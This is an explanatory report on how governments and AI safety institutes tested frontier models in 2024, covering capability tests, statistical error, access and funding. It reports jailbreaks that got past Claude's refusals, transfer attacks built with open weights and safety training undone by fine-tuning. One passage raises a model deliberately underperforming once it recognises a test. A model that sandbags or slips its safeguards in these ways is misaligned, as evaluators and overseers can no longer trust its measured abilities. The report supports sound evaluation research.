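The US institute used five of the eight parts of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work, such as what is wrong with an experimental protocol or how to assemble pieces of DNA. PhD-level experts had also answered the questions, which gave the institute a human baseline. The upgraded Claude did much worse than the experts on protocols, cloning and scientific figures, about as well on tables, and slightly better on DNA and protein sequences when it could use software. Without the software, it scored well below the experts on sequences, so testing the model alone would have missed this ability.

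o1 generally did no better than the experts. But when the testers asked it each cloning question 20 times and took the most frequent answer, it matched them. There were only 33 questions, so this is suggestive rather than solid. The testers also rewrote some of the sequence questions so that the model had to produce an answer instead of choosing one. Scores generally fell, which suggests that the multiple-choice format had been flattering the models. Some of the lost marks were for trivial errors, such as giving 380 as the length of a DNA fragment when the answer was 379.

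These tests all measured ordinary research skill. According to the November report, the published tests did not cover knowledge of biological weapons, and in December the US institute wrote that it remained uncertain how o1's abilities translated into real-world risk.

#### Hacking

In the cyber tests, the model had to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text. The UK institute used 47 such tasks, 32 of them private, and experts rated each by the level of skill it required. The levels included "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer who knows little about security, and apprentice, someone with one to three years of experience in the field.

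The upgraded Claude solved nearly all the easiest tasks and about a third of the apprentice-level ones, but failed the three tasks that the experts rated above apprentice level overall. Of the Cybench tasks it solved, the one that took humans longest had taken the fastest team 75 minutes.

The testers then gave Claude more and more help on tasks it had failed, to find out how much a human would need to contribute. On one apprentice-level task, they told it which attack to use and gave it the skeleton of the code, and it still could not write a working version. Failure with that much help is much better evidence of a missing skill than failure without it, because bad prompting is a less likely explanation. The December report describes no such tests of o1. The British team wrote that they did not have time to assess the upper limit of the model's abilities.

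Specialists from the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency also read transcripts from o1's Cybench test and commented on how realistic the tasks were. o1 solved every task that any other model solved, plus three cryptography problems that none of them had solved.

#### AI development

The US institute also tested how well the models could do machine-learning work, such as training a program to recognise sea creatures in photographs. A score of 0% meant no improvement on a simple starting solution, and 100% meant matching the best human result. The upgraded Claude averaged 57%, which was not a statistically significant improvement on its predecessor. o1 scored about the same as the models it was compared with.

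Both models scored 5% or less on Britain's machine-learning tasks, which included repairing a faulty training run and writing a fast program to remove duplicate data. Such tasks could take an expert hours.

#### Safeguards

The November exercise also tested whether attacks could get past Claude's refusals. The British testers reused an attack they had developed against the previous version, without changing it. The new model complied with 78% of a public set of harmful requests on the first attempt, and with 98% at least once in five attempts. A simple template aimed at agents raised compliance with harmful multi-step tasks from 13% to 84%. The attacks did not appear to make the model less competent. The UK institute concluded that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting answers to malicious queries.

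Another public attack, however, did much worse on the new model than on the old one. And because Claude's measured abilities in hacking and biology were limited, a broken safeguard did not by itself mean a large risk. Still, it counts in the exercise's favour that a government body published a result that a developer would be unlikely to advertise. The public learned of the result when the model had been on sale for four weeks. The o1 exercise did not test safeguards.

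### Would the tests give the same answer twice?

The institutes put error bars on their charts, which many developers did not. For a test in which each task is either solved or not, the standard error is roughly

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

where *p* is the share of tasks solved and *N* the number of tasks. o1's 45% on the 40 Cybench tasks has a standard error of 8 points, and the 35% of the best other model has one of 7.6. On these particular tasks o1 clearly did better. Whether it would be ahead on a different 40 is less certain.

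The British scores rest on fewer tasks. At apprentice level, the upgraded Claude completed five of 14 tasks (36%) and its predecessor completed four (29%). The difference of one task is weak evidence that the new model was better at serious hacking.

The December report also gives two different figures for o1 on the same measure. Its summary puts o1's apprentice-level score at 46%, equal to the best other model, while the detailed results put it at 36%. Solving six of the 13 tasks would give 46%, but no whole number of tasks gives 36%, so that figure is probably a slip. It may have come from the vulnerability-discovery tasks, where o1 did score 36%. Readers could find the mistake only because the institutes published so much detail, but a regulator with a threshold of 40% would have needed to know which figure was right.

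The Americans tested several of the same models in both exercises, which allows a rough check on repeatability. The Cybench results were similar both times. The upgraded Claude's average over single attempts went from 26.5% to 29.8%, o1-preview stayed at 25.8%, and the other two models moved by two percentage points or less.

Scores on MLAgentBench were less stable. The upgraded Claude fell from 57% in November to 49% in December, and the previous Claude from 46% to 30%. Between the two tests, the testers had raised the number of steps from 60 to 100, limited the time that tools could run and changed how a model submitted its work. The December average also covers eight tasks rather than the nine stated in the text, but on the same eight tasks the upgraded Claude still fell from 58% to 49%. The models' ranking stayed the same, so the change in scores would matter little to a researcher comparing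 models, but a great deal to a government that had set a fixed threshold.

The tool-using setup could also badly distort a result. The early version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. Staff added ways for it to recover from errors, but it still succeeded just 24% of the time on a test of working with faulty tools, against 73% for o1-preview, the earlier model from the same company. The gap probably reflects defects in the early version or the way it interacted with the testing software, rather than a real threefold difference in ability.

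Nobody had yet done the most important check, which is for a second team to run the same test independently. The two institutes mostly ran different tests, and their hacking tests ranked the models differently. o1 came first on the American tasks and behind Claude on the easier British ones, though the British gaps were largely within the margin of error. The closest they came to a replication was in safeguards, where the Americans tried the British attack and found that it worked for them too. However, the Americans scored the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, while the British counted whether the model complied.

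That American scoring depended on another AI model, a version of Claude without its usual refusals. Staff adjusted its instructions until its marks resembled their own on 50 sample answers. It then gave the same mark as staff on 32 answers and was within one point on 47. The agreement is decent, but staff had graded without a written rubric and measured the agreement on the same answers they used for tuning.

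In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B on school mathematics, reading comprehension and questions in 14 languages. They wanted to learn how to run a test jointly. NIST acknowledged that the first two benchmarks were "likely saturated", meaning that models already scored too well for the results to be informative. The exercise was sensible practice, but the institutes were still far from having a common test of dangerous abilities.

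### Where each jurisdiction stood

The table applies the five conditions to each jurisdiction as of 31 December 2024. The third column covers tests of dangerous abilities, because the new policies were meant to depend on these tests.

| Jurisdiction | Legal authority | Published method | Valid, repeatable results | Disclosed findings | Consequence for release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Partial: developers above a computing threshold had to report results | Partial: draft guidance and joint test methods | Not established | Partial: two joint reports, after release | None |
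| United Kingdom | None | Partial: techniques, software and joint test methods, with many tasks private | Not established | Partial: biology results withheld | None |
| European Union | In law, not yet applicable | Code still in draft | None | None | In law, not yet applicable |
| China | Yes, for public services | Yes, for content | No: tested content and refusals | No: names of services, not scores | Yes, for public services |
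| Singapore | None | Yes: open toolkits | No: tested mainly other properties | Left to companies | None |
| Japan | None | Partial: general guides | None | None | None |
| South Korea | Law passed, not in force | None | None | None | Law passed, not in force |
| Canada | None | None | None | None | None |

The claim holds without exception if it means that no jurisdiction met all five conditions for frontier risk, and none came close. It is wrong if it means that governments had no published methods or could not measure anything repeatably. China had published exact pass marks, Singapore had published working code, and the American institute got nearly the same Cybench scores twice. But China, which could keep a service off the market, did not test for the abilities in question. Britain and America tested for some of them but could not keep anything off the market. Combining Chinese powers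 with British and American tests would still not have produced an adequate regime, because the institutes said that their results should not be taken to indicate whether a model was "safe or appropriate for release".

No state in 2024 had a reliable method that the public could check. One may still have had a reliable method, but outsiders cannot tell, because Britain did not publish its biology findings and government laboratories may have run better tests in secret.

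METR argues that evaluators can trust a test when a model falls far short on it. That argument still applied to some extent in hacking, where Claude could not finish a half-written exploit. It was weaker in biology, where o1 had matched experts on one set of questions when it could answer repeatedly. Both joint reports say that once a model reaches expert level, evaluators need other evidence, such as laboratory trials with people. Neither institute had published such evidence.

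## Why the tests of 2024 could not carry the weight put on them

The American and British institutes had good reason to say that their results did not show whether a model was safe to release. A decision to release a model usually rests on the inference that if evaluators could not get it to do something dangerous, attackers will not be able to either. In 2024 this inference could be wrong for several reasons. Evaluators might have overlooked the real threat, or chosen a task that had little to do with it. They might have brought out only part of the model's ability. The test might have been faulty, or they might have run it too few times to learn much.

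### Threats that nobody tested for

Evaluators can test only for threats that somebody has thought of. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, looked for gaps in the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm counted only if an AI model caused it directly and it would not have happened without the model.

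This definition leaves out harm that several models cause together. The invented attacker from the first section had a 0.1% overall chance of success. Suppose one company's model makes a sound plan certain instead of 50% likely, and another company's model raises the chance of producing the agent from 2% to 4%. Each model alone doubles the overall chance to 0.2%, and using both raises it to 0.4%. If each company's threshold for concern were a threefold increase, both models would pass.

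The definition also leaves out indirect causes. Kasirzadeh gives the example of advanced models setting off an international arms race that makes conflict more likely. This criticism is fair but harder to act on, because no laboratory can measure a model's contribution to an arms race, and Kasirzadeh accepts that predicting such long chains of events would be enormously complex. Testing combinations of models is much more practical, since evaluators can let participants in a trial use more than one.

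The numbers in the definition are also a problem. Anthropic's threshold was thousands of deaths, while Shevlane and colleagues had put extreme harm at tens of thousands. Kasirzadeh found no rigorous justification for Anthropic's figure, and warned that a company could argue for a higher threshold to keep its model in a lower risk class.

An AI model may identify some threats before any person does. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggest that a language model also trained on genomic data might spot biological dangers that humans miss. They think misuse by people is easier to cover, because evaluators then need to foresee only what human attackers could find. Even so, they considered it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 were missing important threats.

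### High scores and real ability

Even when evaluators have identified the right threat, they still need a substitute task, which may measure something else. By 2024 a language model could pass the bar exam. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by 96 experts, points out that this did not mean the model could write effective legal briefs. The exam probably works better for people because someone who can pass it tends to have other skills that lawyers need. A model can have the knowledge without those skills.

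Biology tests had the same weakness. The o1 model matched experts on cloning questions, but those questions could not show what would happen if a novice followed its advice in a laboratory.

The bigger safety worry is a model that fails the test but still has the dangerous ability. In an earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart point out that a failed test is reassuring only if a model must be able to do the test task in order to do the dangerous one. Evaluators who tested only for software exploits would call a model harmless if it failed, even though it might still get into a network by persuading an employee to reveal a password.

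Even a well-made test supports only a narrow prediction. If a model gets 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions right, it will probably do about as well on more questions from that set, but attackers don't draw their targets from a standard set. The *International AI Safety Report* concluded that model tests could not give reliable figures for risk without strong assumptions about how people would use the model, and that such assumptions were hard to justify for a technology with countless uses.

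Other methods get closer to real conditions. Red-teamers can adapt their attacks to each model, which a fixed list of questions cannot do. But developers failed to find many of the jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) that others discovered later. Two teams may also find different things, because the results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they try and which tools they have. In trials of uplift, researchers have to imitate ordinary use and decide what to count as uplift. The experts suggested a series of increasingly realistic trials, much as drug developers move from animal to human trials.

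### A failed test is only a lower bound

Tests establish only a lower bound on a model's ability, because a model that fails a task might complete it with different prompts, tools or training. Evaluators have no principled way to tell how far the true limit lies above that bound.

GPT-4 Turbo's results on CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests, show how large the gap can be. At first, the model exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities, programming errors that let an attacker write data beyond the space reserved for it in memory. A research effort called Project Naptime then gave the model better scaffolding, the software through which a model uses tools and works in steps, without retraining it. Barnett and Thiergart report that the model then exploited 71% of the vulnerabilities on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. If a regulator had set a limit of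 50%, the new scaffolding would have changed its decision from approval to rejection.

This weakens METR's argument that evaluators can be confident when a model falls far short of a dangerous ability. The 5% score mostly reflected a poor setup, even though it looked like a comfortable margin. The argument works better where evaluators have already put much effort into elicitation, as METR did, or where the model fails even with generous help, as Claude did with the half-written exploit. Even then, somebody may invent a better method after the model's release.

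How much this matters depends on the threat. To assess misuse, evaluators need only be better than attackers at bringing out dangerous abilities. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle if evaluators can use versions of the model without safety training and train them further on the dangerous task, while attackers have only a monitored online service. The advantage disappears if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. It is also probably easier to outdo amateurs than to outdo a state with its own specialists.

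A model that acts on its own is harder to test, because evaluators would need to find something close to the true limit of its ability. It might use skills they had failed to discover, underperform on purpose if it recognised the test, or learn a missing skill from material it reads while working. A model that narrowly fails each part of a task in testing might therefore still complete the whole task.

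### Fragile prompts and poor benchmarks

A language model generates its answer from the exact text it receives, so rewording a question or changing its layout can change the answer, even if a human reader would see no difference in meaning. The *International AI Safety Report* cites research in which small changes to prompts had significant effects on benchmark scores. Other parts of the test setup also affect scores, and changes to them may explain the upgraded Claude's drop on MLAgentBench between November and December. A published score is hard to interpret without a full account of the setup.

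Grading can also introduce errors. Evaluators increasingly use one model to grade another's answers, and the experts cite a concern that models give higher marks to answers from their own family. That concern applies to the US institute's use of one version of Claude to grade another.

Many benchmarks also had basic faults. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) assessed 24 of them, 16 for general-purpose and similar large models and eight for other kinds of AI. Its 46 criteria came from interviews and earlier research and covered design, implementation, documentation and maintenance. A benchmark received 15 points for each criterion it fully met, 10 for each it partly met, 5 if its developers only mentioned the issue, and 0 otherwise. At least two researchers scored each benchmark and had to agree on the result. An average of 10 or more counted as reasonably good.

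MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that leading developers routinely reported, came last with 5.5. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, scored 11.0. Developers published results on both without mentioning the difference in quality, and the UK institute's Inspect software included both.

The benchmarks were weakest at helping a second team check a result. Only three of the 24 had an easy-to-run script for reproducing all their original results. Four had a script for some of the results, and 17 had none. For 14 benchmarks, the developers had neither run the same model several times nor reported any statistical uncertainty. Without this information, a reader can't tell whether the difference between two models' scores is larger than the difference between two runs of the same model.

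These scores measure good practice more than accuracy. Reuel and colleagues gave every criterion equal weight, so a missing contact address counted as much as a missing definition of the ability being tested. They left it to specialists to judge whether each benchmark measured what it claimed to. They also looked only at public benchmarks, so their findings don't apply directly to the institutes' private tests for dangerous abilities, which outsiders could not check.

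No method fully prevents test questions from leaking into training data. Benchmark developers can encrypt the questions or attach a unique string of characters so that companies can filter them out, but they can't force companies to filter them.

### How little ten failures prove

Chance affects any test with a limited number of questions or attempts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from all the questions its designers could have asked. The score then estimates an underlying skill, with a standard error that shrinks as the number of questions grows. Miller, who worked at Anthropic, notes that researchers usually highlighted the highest score without checking whether the lead was statistically significant.

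The usual formula for the standard error assumes that the questions are independent, and often they are not. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, so a model that misreads one passage may get several answers wrong. On real results from Anthropic's models, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points with the usual formula and 1.34 with one that allows for the grouping. This raises the 95% margin of error from about 0.9 points to 2.6. The 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as roughly 1,000 independent ones would have.

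Asking the same questions repeatedly helps only up to a point. Miller separates the error into two parts, which for *n* questions with *K* answers each gives

$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{K}\right)$$

Here Var(*x*) measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for the model, and σ² is the average variation between its answers to the same question. More answers per question reduce only the second part. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly, a second answer to each question cuts the total variance by a third and four answers cut it by half, but the cut can never exceed two-thirds. More attempts at the British institute's 14 apprentice-level hacking tasks could not have made up for the small number of tasks.

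When a model never succeeds, the standard formula breaks down completely. It gives a standard error of zero, as if the evaluators had proved that success was impossible. A better approach is to ask how high the true success rate *p* could be before *n* failures in a row became implausible. The probability of *n* independent failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

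$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For ten failures, the limit is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/10</sup>, or about 26%. So a model that succeeds a quarter of the time could plausibly fail ten trials in a row. The table gives the limit for other numbers of trials.

| Trials without a success | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The second row fits Britain's three hacking tasks above apprentice level, all of which the upgraded Claude failed. If those three were a random sample of such tasks, the result would be compatible with Claude being able to solve as many as 63% of them. (The testers also had the logs of its attempts, which tell them more than the count of failures.)

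Even 300 clean trials may not be enough. An attacker who can make 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A limit of 1% would be much more reassuring for a single attempt at an attack that needs expensive materials.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that each has the same chance of success. Ten runs that are bound to produce the same answer count as one trial, so the limit goes back up to 95%. Ten attempts at one task also provide little evidence about other tasks. The calculation also assumes that the graders recognise every success and that the trials resemble what an attacker would do. It can't allow for better elicitation, so three hundred failures with poor scaffolding limit the success rate only for that scaffolding.

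Statistical error was the easiest of these problems to fix. The methods are decades old, and Inspect already calculated the basic standard error correctly, but the habit of using them spread slowly. *evalci* (2026), which presents free software for these calculations, reanalyses one public ranking of models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

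### Declare the assumptions, or stop

In November 2024, Barnett and Thiergart based a proposal for regulators on these problems. *Declare and Justify* argues that an evaluation supports a claim of safety only if several assumptions hold, so a developer who makes the claim should have to state and defend them. The three main assumptions for an existing model are as follows.

| Assumption | Misuse by people | A model acting on its own |
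|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every relevant threat | May be justifiable, if they can foresee whatever attackers could find | Much harder, because a model may notice threats that people do not |
| A model that fails the test task cannot do the dangerous one | May be justifiable, with enough specialist knowledge | No clear way to justify it |
| Evaluators have brought out enough of the model's ability | May be justifiable, if they have better access than attackers | No clear way to justify it |

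Companies also used tests to forecast what their next models would be able to do, which requires more assumptions. They looked for warning signs, lesser abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in computing power. Forecasting from warning signs works only if the sign always comes first and the gap is wide enough for a test to fall within it. If both abilities depend on a third factor, they may appear together. Better algorithms can also shrink the gap without any increase in computing power. Barnett and Thiergart thought that evaluators could monitor such factors if developers reported them honestly. But evaluators had no record of accurate forecasts, and there might be too few generations of models before a dangerous one to establish such a record.

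Under the proposal, developers would publish their assumptions and justifications, except for details that might help attackers, and outside experts would review them. Regulation could then require development to stop if the tests showed a sufficiently high probability of danger, now or in a future model, without adequate precautions. It could also require a stop if the developer failed to list its assumptions or the reviewers found the justifications inadequate. For high-risk systems, Barnett and Thiergart wanted the assumptions to hold "with very high probability".

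They thought developers should probably still run evaluations even when the assumptions can't be justified, as long as nobody uses the results to argue that a model is safe.

The first argument for relying on imperfect tests is that a positive result depends on far fewer assumptions than a negative one. If a model breaks into a practice system, poor elicitation can't explain its success. Likewise, the British team's successful attack on Claude's safeguards is just as informative whether or not there are threats nobody has identified. Tests had also affected companies' judgements. The *International AI Safety Report* records that one major developer raised its rating of its best model's biological risk from low to medium because of new evidence from tests.

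Tests can also improve through use. GPT-4 Turbo's first score on CyberSecEval 2 was far too low, but because the benchmark existed, other researchers could rerun it and find the mistake. Beth Barnes of METR made the same argument to Henshall about flawed safety plans. However, corrections can come late, and GPT-4 Turbo was already in public use when the better result appeared. A late correction does little harm if the ability is limited, but could be disastrous if the model gives real help towards a biological weapon.

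Both sides would therefore run the tests and act on a bad result, but they disagree about what should happen when a test finds nothing. Barnett and Thiergart think a developer who can't justify the assumptions should not proceed. They also say that nobody knows how to justify several of those assumptions, so applying the rule strictly to models that might act on their own would amount to a moratorium. Their proposal also depends on identifying high-risk systems beforehand, which is partly what the tests are for. A regulator would need some other trigger, such as the computing power used in training, and a number to replace "very high probability".

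The duty to declare assumptions is easier to defend than the duty to stop. It takes little work, and it would have made the results of 2024 more useful. To explain why 5% was close to the limit of a model's hacking ability, a developer would have had to say what scaffolding it had tried. The duty to stop is harder to justify the further a model falls short of a catastrophic ability after serious elicitation. Most models of 2024 probably fell well short in hacking, but in biology the evidence was too thin to tell.

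### The International AI Safety Report

The countries at the Bletchley summit had agreed to support a shared scientific review of advanced AI. The interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (May 2024), concluded that existing technical methods "cannot provide strong assurances" against most harms from general-purpose AI. The full *International AI Safety Report* followed in January 2025, using evidence published before 5 December 2024. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and its 96 contributors included a panel nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The writers had full control of the content and made no policy recommendations. The reviewers included companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

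The experts described existing evaluations as mainly "spot checks" of how a model behaves in particular situations. These checks can reveal hazards before release, but they often miss hazards and can overestimate or underestimate abilities and risks, because test conditions differ from the real world. The experts found no fully validated, systematic way to assess the severity or likelihood of harms from general-purpose AI. They said policies that depend on such assessments would need "a substantially more mature field".

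The experts sorted the available methods into tests of the model, red-teaming, field tests under realistic conditions and studies of long-term effects. They thought all four were necessary but would still not guarantee anything about the likelihood or severity of harm. Researchers had not yet established how valid and reliable each method was, or how to combine the results into practical advice. The experts also criticised the practice of assessing models only after building them. In older safety-critical industries, engineers analyse the causes and consequences of failure during design, when they can still change the product cheaply.

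This conclusion strongly supports the claim that no jurisdiction had a reliable method, since governments had nominated many of the experts who reached it. But the experts were judging the science and did not audit each country's testing. They also called quantitative methods very useful despite their significant limitations, thought the methods could be greatly improved, and cited the American and British evaluation of Claude as a sign of progress.

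They also explained why governments could not simply wait for better methods. If policymakers act on weak evidence, their measures may be useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, a sudden jump in ability may leave them unprepared. One such jump came after the review was written but before it was published, when OpenAI announced early results for its o3 model. The model did markedly better than any earlier one on some of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a note that there was no public information about what o3 could do in the real world. A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still described evidence on the risks as "slow to emerge and difficult to assess".

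## Why evaluators lacked access, authority and staff

In 2024, AI companies decided how much of a model outsiders could examine and for how long, so better methods alone would not have fixed the problems with that year's tests. No British or American law required the companies to give outsiders access to a model before release. Independent researchers who tested a product without permission could lose their accounts or face a lawsuit. The government institutes were new, and they hired from the companies whose models they tested.

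### What each level of access can establish

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares what auditors can learn from different kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the model's internal calculations and the ability to train it further. "Outside-the-box" access means information about how the company built and uses the model. As far as the public knew in January 2024, outside auditors of the leading models had black-box access and limited documentation.

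The table adds an intermediate case, in which the evaluator queries a version of the model without its safeguards.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the released product | Ask test questions and try attacks | That a danger exists, if a test reveals one; a clean result supports little |
| Querying a version without safeguards | Ask the same questions with no filters or refusals in the way | Whether a low score reflects missing ability or a working safeguard |
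| Working with the weights | Run stronger attacks, train the model further, study its internal calculations | With more confidence, though never certainty, that an ability is absent |
| Reading internal documents | Check training data, methods and the company's own tests | Whether the company's account is accurate, and where to look for problems |

A model can receive far more inputs than anyone could try, so querying it can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out. When a commercial product declines a request, an outsider often can't tell whether a filter caught the question, the model refused, or the interface cut off the answer. The difference matters if someone steals the weights, because the thief gets the model without the company's filters.

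An evaluator who has a model's weights can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for an input that defeats the safeguards. Without the weights, the search is much less efficient. Researchers produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using the weights of an open model to develop an attack, then trying it on the closed models. Attackers can do the same, so an evaluator with only black-box access may be no better equipped than they are.

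Evaluators can also look for hidden abilities by training a model further. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the knowledge often remains, and researchers have almost entirely undone this safety training with a small number of harmful examples. The risk is greatest when a developer publishes the weights or, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5, lets customers train the model themselves.

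Studying a model's internal calculations could in principle provide evidence that a behaviour is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' political views. An auditor with black-box access could only look for flattery in conversations, while one with white-box access could check whether the model's internal state differs at all between users who say they are conservative and users who say they are liberal. If it doesn't, the model has nothing to base the flattery on. But in 2024 these techniques were too immature for anyone to analyse a large model this thoroughly.

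*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the minimum for any audit because such tests are easy to repeat, work on any kind of model and measure what the system actually does. Evaluators can accept this minimum and still want deeper access. The joint tests of Claude and o1 produced useful findings with queries and software tools, and evaluators needed deeper access only to argue that a model lacked an ability.

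Companies have good reason to hesitate to give auditors access, since leaked weights would expose trade secrets and could help criminals. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses remotely while the weights stay on the company's servers, or hosting the auditors on site. Remote access was still an open research problem, partly because a skilled auditor could reconstruct the weights from some internal data. On-site inspection avoids most of that problem, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already has more than 300 inspectors who work on site at nuclear facilities. Auditors might also pose a smaller risk of leaks than employees, whom competitors regularly recruit.

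### The British dispute over early access

In 2023 some developers promised to give the British government "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes", according to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024). The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* describes this as a voluntary commitment by Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic to provide their latest models before release. At Bletchley, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that companies and governments would work together to test new models before release.

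In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared models with the institute before deployment and that only Google DeepMind had, according to a summary in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Anthropic had already released Claude 3, which the newsletter called the most powerful language model available to the public.

UK AISI's account had a different emphasis. It said in February that it had begun pre-deployment testing, and in a later post it described "real engagement from the leading companies". Both accounts could be true if one company had cooperated fully and others were still negotiating. The companies may not have broken any promise, because "early or priority access" need not mean access to every new model before its release, and the Bletchley statement did not oblige any company to submit one. Sunak had made a loose understanding sound firmer than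 it was.

The dispute was partly resolved by the end of the year, when the institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release. In 2026 CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* listed OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as sharing frontier models before deployment. But the institute still had no right to a particular model, a working version of it or a minimum testing period. With o1, it had only a faulty early version to test and ran out of time. Kolt and colleagues point out that aviation regulators, by contrast, can make sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology.

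### Testing without permission

Most independent researchers have no agreement with a developer and use the public product like any other customer. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of what a safety test involves, including bypassing safeguards. The companies could close a researcher's account without appeal. The paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. In the one case it describes, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing work.

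Researchers in the United States also faced legal risks. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows a company to sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who bypass technical protections on copyrighted work. It was unclear how either law applied to jailbreaks, but OpenAI had argued that the New York Times hacked its model while gathering evidence for a copyright lawsuit.

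It is hard to know how much research these risks prevented. Longpre and colleagues relied on informal discussions with people who had chosen to do safety research, and acknowledged that this excluded anyone who had been deterred. Many researchers published jailbreaks anyway, and OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. The risks more clearly affected which models researchers studied. Much of the work focused on OpenAI's models and on Meta's Llama 2, which researchers could download and test without risking the loss of an account.

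The researchers proposed two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who tested its model in good faith and followed set rules, such as reporting flaws promptly and keeping the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend their accounts and would reinstate any it suspended by mistake. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith, whereas the policies of Meta and Anthropic then let those companies decide alone.

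Because criminals could claim to be researchers, the proposal protects conduct rather than people, and anyone who misused their findings would lose the protection. This works better for lawsuits, which come afterwards, than for account suspensions, because a company has to decide immediately whether to block a user who keeps asking about pathogens. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers in advance. OpenAI extended its existing policy to academic safety research after reading a draft of the proposal. Even a full safe harbour would secure only black-box access to products already on sale, and a company's promise cannot protect anyone from criminal prosecution.

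### Money and people

TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) put UK AISI's public funding at £100 million ($127 million) and its budget at around ten times that of its American counterpart. UK AISI has since reported funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, which makes it a substantial laboratory by government or academic standards.

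An exact comparison with the developers is impossible because they publish so little about their spending. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 companies and found that only IBM and Writer disclosed the cost of building their main model. Only those two and AI21 Labs disclosed how they organised the teams responsible. Anthropic's settlement of a single copyright case gives some idea of the difference in scale. It was for $1.5 billion, about 12 times the £100 million that the British institute had received.

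The funding gap probably matters less than it seems, because testing a model costs far less than training one. A shortage of skilled staff is harder to overcome, since an evaluator of biological risk, for example, has to understand both pathogens and language models. The institute recruited senior staff from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which gave it expertise and helped it win the companies' trust. But this did not remove the risk Anderljung and colleagues had raised, that officials would serve the industry they oversee.

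### How much the developers disclosed

Outsiders who can't test a model properly have to rely on what its developer publishes. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored developers on 100 indicators of transparency, covering topics from training data to the effects of the finished product. A developer gets a point for each item it discloses adequately.

| Edition | Companies scored | Companies that supplied a report | Average score | Highest score |
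|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | None requested | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 14 of 19 contacted | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 7 of 23 contacted | 41 | 95 |

The averages for 2024 and 2025 are not directly comparable, although Wan and colleagues describe the fall as a reversal of earlier progress. For the 2025 edition, they introduced 55 new indicators, adapted 36 from older ones and kept nine unchanged. They also made several indicators stricter and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. The drop in participation is better evidence that companies had become less open. Some also stopped publishing certain information. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used in training, but it did not do so in 2025.

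Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only IBM provided the code and prompts that another team would need to repeat its risk evaluation. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers could not tell how much of a score came from memorised answers. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish more about capabilities than risks because good capability scores help to sell a model, while published risks could invite lawsuits.

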